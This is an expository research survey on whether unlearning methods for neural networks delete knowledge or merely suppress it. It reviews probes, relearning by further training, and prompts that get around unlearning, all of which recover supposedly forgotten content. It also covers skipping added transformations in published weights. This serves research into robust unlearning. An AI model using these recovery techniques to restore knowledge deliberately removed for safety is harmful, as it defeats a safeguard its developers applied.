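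An added step that merges vectors has no inverse, but it can still be removed. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) makes image classifiers forget by adding a small transformation of their features instead of retraining the whole network, which makes one version up to 757 times faster. The rest of the network is unchanged, so anyone with the model's files can skip the added step and use the original features. This kind of edit may suit a company that runs the model on its own servers, but not one that publishes the weights.

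### Suppressing an answer without deleting it

Unlearning means training a model to lose some knowledge. Researchers often judge it by whether the model still gives the answers it was trained to forget, but the model's hidden states can contain an answer that the model doesn't give.

A language model's last step multiplies the final state by a matrix W to get a score for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If moving the state along some direction v adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities don't change. The state can therefore encode the answer along v without affecting the output.

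*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a theorem that separately bounds the information in the state and in the output. The theorem assumes that the state contains random noise independent of the prompt, which an ordinary network doesn't have. The argument about the softmax doesn't need that assumption.

They also trained a new output matrix for each layer of real models on 80% of the forgotten questions and answers, and tested it on the other 20%. After unlearning with a method called NPO, a Llama 2 model gave the wrong year, 2004, for a party described in a news article. The new matrix three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005.

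Such recoveries need a comparison with a model that never learned the material, because the new matrix can learn some of it from its own training examples. Even that comparison may be inconclusive. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) restored the forgotten classes in image classifiers after unlearning had reduced accuracy on them to 0%. But restoration also worked well on classifiers retrained without those classes, which the paper attributes to knowledge from earlier pretraining.

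*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that unlearning methods for classifiers mainly change the final layer's weights, so that those weights no longer line up with the features of the forgotten classes. The layers below keep those features, and a new linear probe can use them.

The training objective often asks for nothing more. In the small network of Samanta and colleagues, the loss for the feature to be suppressed was

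(y − t)²/16 + y²,

where t is the feature's true size and y is the network's output. The minimum is at y = t/17. The network can therefore reach the best possible loss by dividing its old output by 17 if that output was correct, and division by 17 is invertible. In a version with a smooth activation function, suppression reduced the typical size of the output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUROC for detecting the feature stayed at 0.85.

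The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) similarly classifies methods that raise the loss on the texts to be forgotten as "behavioral suppression", because they mainly change the model's output.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, PARS, also penalizes the model when output matrices at several layers can predict the forgotten text. On news articles, the model's overlap with the original wording was 0.9 out of 100 after PARS and 0 after the best competing methods. Further training on a small part of the forgotten material raised the overlap to 26.8 with PARS and to between 39.5 and 78.9 with the other methods. PARS therefore made the text harder to recover, but these results can't show whether it removed the text or hid it better.

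### Reading knowledge directly from small networks

Nobody can list everything a language model's weights store. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks small enough to read. Each network learned to answer yes if any of a logical formula's clauses, such as "x₆ and x₁₅ and x₁₁ and x₁₀", was true. The first layer's weights show which neurons detect which clause, so each clause can stand for one piece of knowledge.

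They made the networks forget a clause in three ways:

- Gradient ascent changes the weights so that the loss on examples of the clause goes up.
- The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to be better at the clause, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.
- Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on examples that don't involve the clause.

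They then trained each network further and counted the clause as recovered if, within 60 rounds, the network detected it in at least 80% of test examples. The distances in the table compare the weights for the clause before and after unlearning. A distance is 0 if the weights point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The two figures are for neurons that detect clauses and neurons that prevent false alarms.

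| Method | Distance from old weights | Recovered by training on the clause | Recovered by training on all clauses | Recovered by training on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 and 0.002 | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 and 0.017 | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Distillation | 1.013 and 0.989 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Any network could learn the forgotten clause by training on it, so recovery after that training is weak evidence that the knowledge survived. The recovery in the last column is much stronger evidence, because examples of the other clauses don't show what the forgotten one was. Gradient ascent and task vectors must have left knowledge of it in the weights.

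It is less certain that distillation removed the clause. Renumbering a network's hidden neurons and rearranging the next layer's weights to match doesn't change what the network computes. This is the case where the cancelled matrix R is a permutation. A new network that had learned the clause would probably store it in different neurons, so its distance from the old network would also be large, and a large distance doesn't show that the clause is gone. The distilled networks also failed to relearn the clause from data that included it, but they may just be slow to learn new clauses. The best reason to think they lack the clause is that their training examples didn't include it.

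Kodama and colleagues also compared the direction of the weight changes during recovery with the direction of the erasure. For task vectors, between 91% and 100% of the change lay along the same line as the erasure on average. A random direction would give about 42% for a clause with four variables and 29% for one with eight. They conclude that further training tends to reverse the erasure. The two changes could also line up because all the variables in a clause play the same role, so erasure and retraining may each shift the variables' weights by similar amounts.

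### Knowledge traces in language models

Hong and colleagues looked for similar traces in Llama 2 and OLMo, two language models with 7 billion parameters each. The MLP in every transformer layer outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors stored in the weights. Multiplying one of these vectors by the model's output matrix shows which tokens that vector makes more likely. For one vector, the top tokens included pieces of "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "Hermione".

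Each model has 352,256 such vectors. Hong and colleagues discarded 30% using a simple score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top tokens of each remaining vector expressed a concept, and checked the best ones by hand. They then added noise to each chosen vector and kept the 285 for which this changed the model's answers about the vector's concept much more than its answers about other concepts.

The table gives results for Llama 2. The first column shows how much a vector's top 200 tokens overlap before and after unlearning. The other columns show how much wording the model's answers share before and after. In every column, 1 means no change.

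| Method | Top tokens | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| DPO, which trains on preferred answers | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| RMU, which disrupts hidden states | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT, which edits facts in the weights | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle, which damages the one known vector | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

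Gradient ascent, DPO and RMU changed the answers a lot but barely changed the vector. They changed answers about other concepts nearly as much, so a large part of their effect was general damage.

Comparing Needle with the other methods isn't fair, because Needle is given the vector to damage in advance, and its low score in the first column follows from that design. Its score in the second column is more informative. The answers about the concept kept about half their original wording, and Hong and colleagues think other parameters also store the concept. Deleting one vector from the weights can leave copies of a concept, just as deleting the concept from one hidden state does.

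To test whether the model still used the intact vectors, Hong and colleagues measured how strongly questions about ten concepts activated them. The average activation was 2.50 in the original model and 2.14 after unlearning with a variant of gradient ascent. Prompts designed to get around the unlearning raised it to as much as 3.51, so the model could still use the stored knowledge.

### Deleting concept directions from the weights

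*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that edits many of these MLP vectors at once. A single vector often mixes several concepts, so PISCES first separates them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of many simpler features.

1. Find the features whose top or bottom tokens clearly belong to the concept.
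2. Find the MLP vectors in which these features are strong.
3. Set those features to a fixed negative value in each selected vector, turn the result back into an ordinary vector and put it in place of the old one.

The fixed value replaces the feature's old strength, though overlapping features may preserve part of it. PISCES leaves MLP vectors unchanged if the feature is weak in them, because the autoencoder's small errors would add up if it edited every vector.

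Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on eleven concepts, with 50 questions for each. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's, first for Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and then for Llama 3.1 (8 billion). For the further training, they used texts about the concept after removing the answers to the test questions.

| Method | Questions about the concept | Questions about similar topics | Questions about the concept after further training |
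|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 and 7.7 | 84.1 and 87.6 | 51.5 and 65.4 |
| RMU | 21.8 and 8.3 | 77.2 and 86.7 | 79.4 and 93.2 |
| ELM | 15.0 and 21.2 | 53.9 and 71.1 | 85.4 and 103.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.1 and 24.5 | 38.0 and 58.7 | 52.1 and 100.8 |

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports that ELM, which trains a small update to the weights, brings models close to random guessing on the erased subjects. In this comparison, most or all of the accuracy lost with ELM came back. PISCES lost less of its effect, but more than half of the original accuracy still returned. The training texts left out the answers, so much of the knowledge that returned was probably still in the weights. On Gemma, MEMIT kept as much of its effect as PISCES, but it did much more damage to similar topics.

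PISCES edits only the MLP vectors, but attention layers may also store knowledge. It also depends on the autoencoder having a clear feature for the concept. It worked well for golf and baseball but less well for uranium, which had poor features.

### Can anyone run unlearning backwards?

The proof that training keeps prompts distinct relies on each gradient step being locally invertible almost everywhere. If unlearning is also a chain of invertible steps, the new weights determine the old ones, which suggests that unlearning can never delete anything. But by the same reasoning, a trained model would still contain its random initial weights.

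A locally invertible map can still merge points that are far apart. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, prove that for almost all step sizes, gradient steps don't collapse regions with volume into sets without volume. They illustrate this with a single weight θ and the loss

θ⁴/2 − 3θ² + 8 for θ between −2 and 2, and θ² elsewhere.

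A gradient step of size 0.5 sends every weight above 2 to zero. A step of size 0.25 doesn't send a whole interval of weights to one value, but it still isn't invertible. The gradient is −4 at θ = 1 and 8 at θ = 4, so a step from either weight leads to 2, and you can't tell from the new weight whether the old one was 1 or 4.

Small enough steps are invertible everywhere if there is a limit on how fast the gradient changes. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves this for a loss f whose gradient has Lipschitz constant ℓ and a step size α below 1/ℓ. If two weight vectors x and y led to the same result, then

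‖x − y‖ = α‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ αℓ‖x − y‖,

which is impossible for different vectors because αℓ is less than 1. In the one-weight example ℓ is 18, so the guarantee covers only steps below about 0.056. Many real networks have no such limit. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar note that deep ReLU networks with the usual cross-entropy loss don't.

Even when every gradient step is invertible, undoing it requires the loss, and therefore the texts the model is supposed to forget. Suppose a weight θ equals a secret K, which is 1 or −1. Take one gradient step of size 1 on the loss Kθ. The gradient is K, so the step changes θ to θ − K. For either value of K, this is a shift that adding K undoes. But the new weight is 0 in both cases, so K can't be recovered from it. The step is a class-wise invertible map, like the edits that depend on a person's gender, so the theorem about a single fixed map doesn't apply.

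Reversing this step requires already knowing K. More generally, only someone who already has the forgotten texts can reverse unlearning, although the old weights may have contained more knowledge of the subject than those texts do.

Reversing real training requires more than the training texts. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, reversed gradient descent with momentum, in which each step also depends on the velocity, a running average of earlier gradients. Their procedure needs the final weights and velocity, along with the settings and exact loss at every step. It also needs the digits that rounding discards, which they had to save during training. Without those digits, the errors grow exponentially and the recovered weights end up far from the originals.

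A step that keeps 90% of the velocity discards log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15, bits per weight. Over 1,000 steps of unlearning on a model with 7 billion weights, the discarded digits total about 133 gigabytes, nearly ten times the size of the model in a 16-bit format.

The recoveries in these experiments worked because unlearning had barely changed the relevant weights or had changed only the output. None of them involved running the training backwards. Often nothing in the training causes the stored knowledge to change. In the small network with the suppressed feature, the feature's weights shrank because the feature disturbed the other outputs. When Samanta and colleagues repeated that training with the feature absent from every input, its weights had a gradient of exactly zero and kept their full length through all 5,000 steps.
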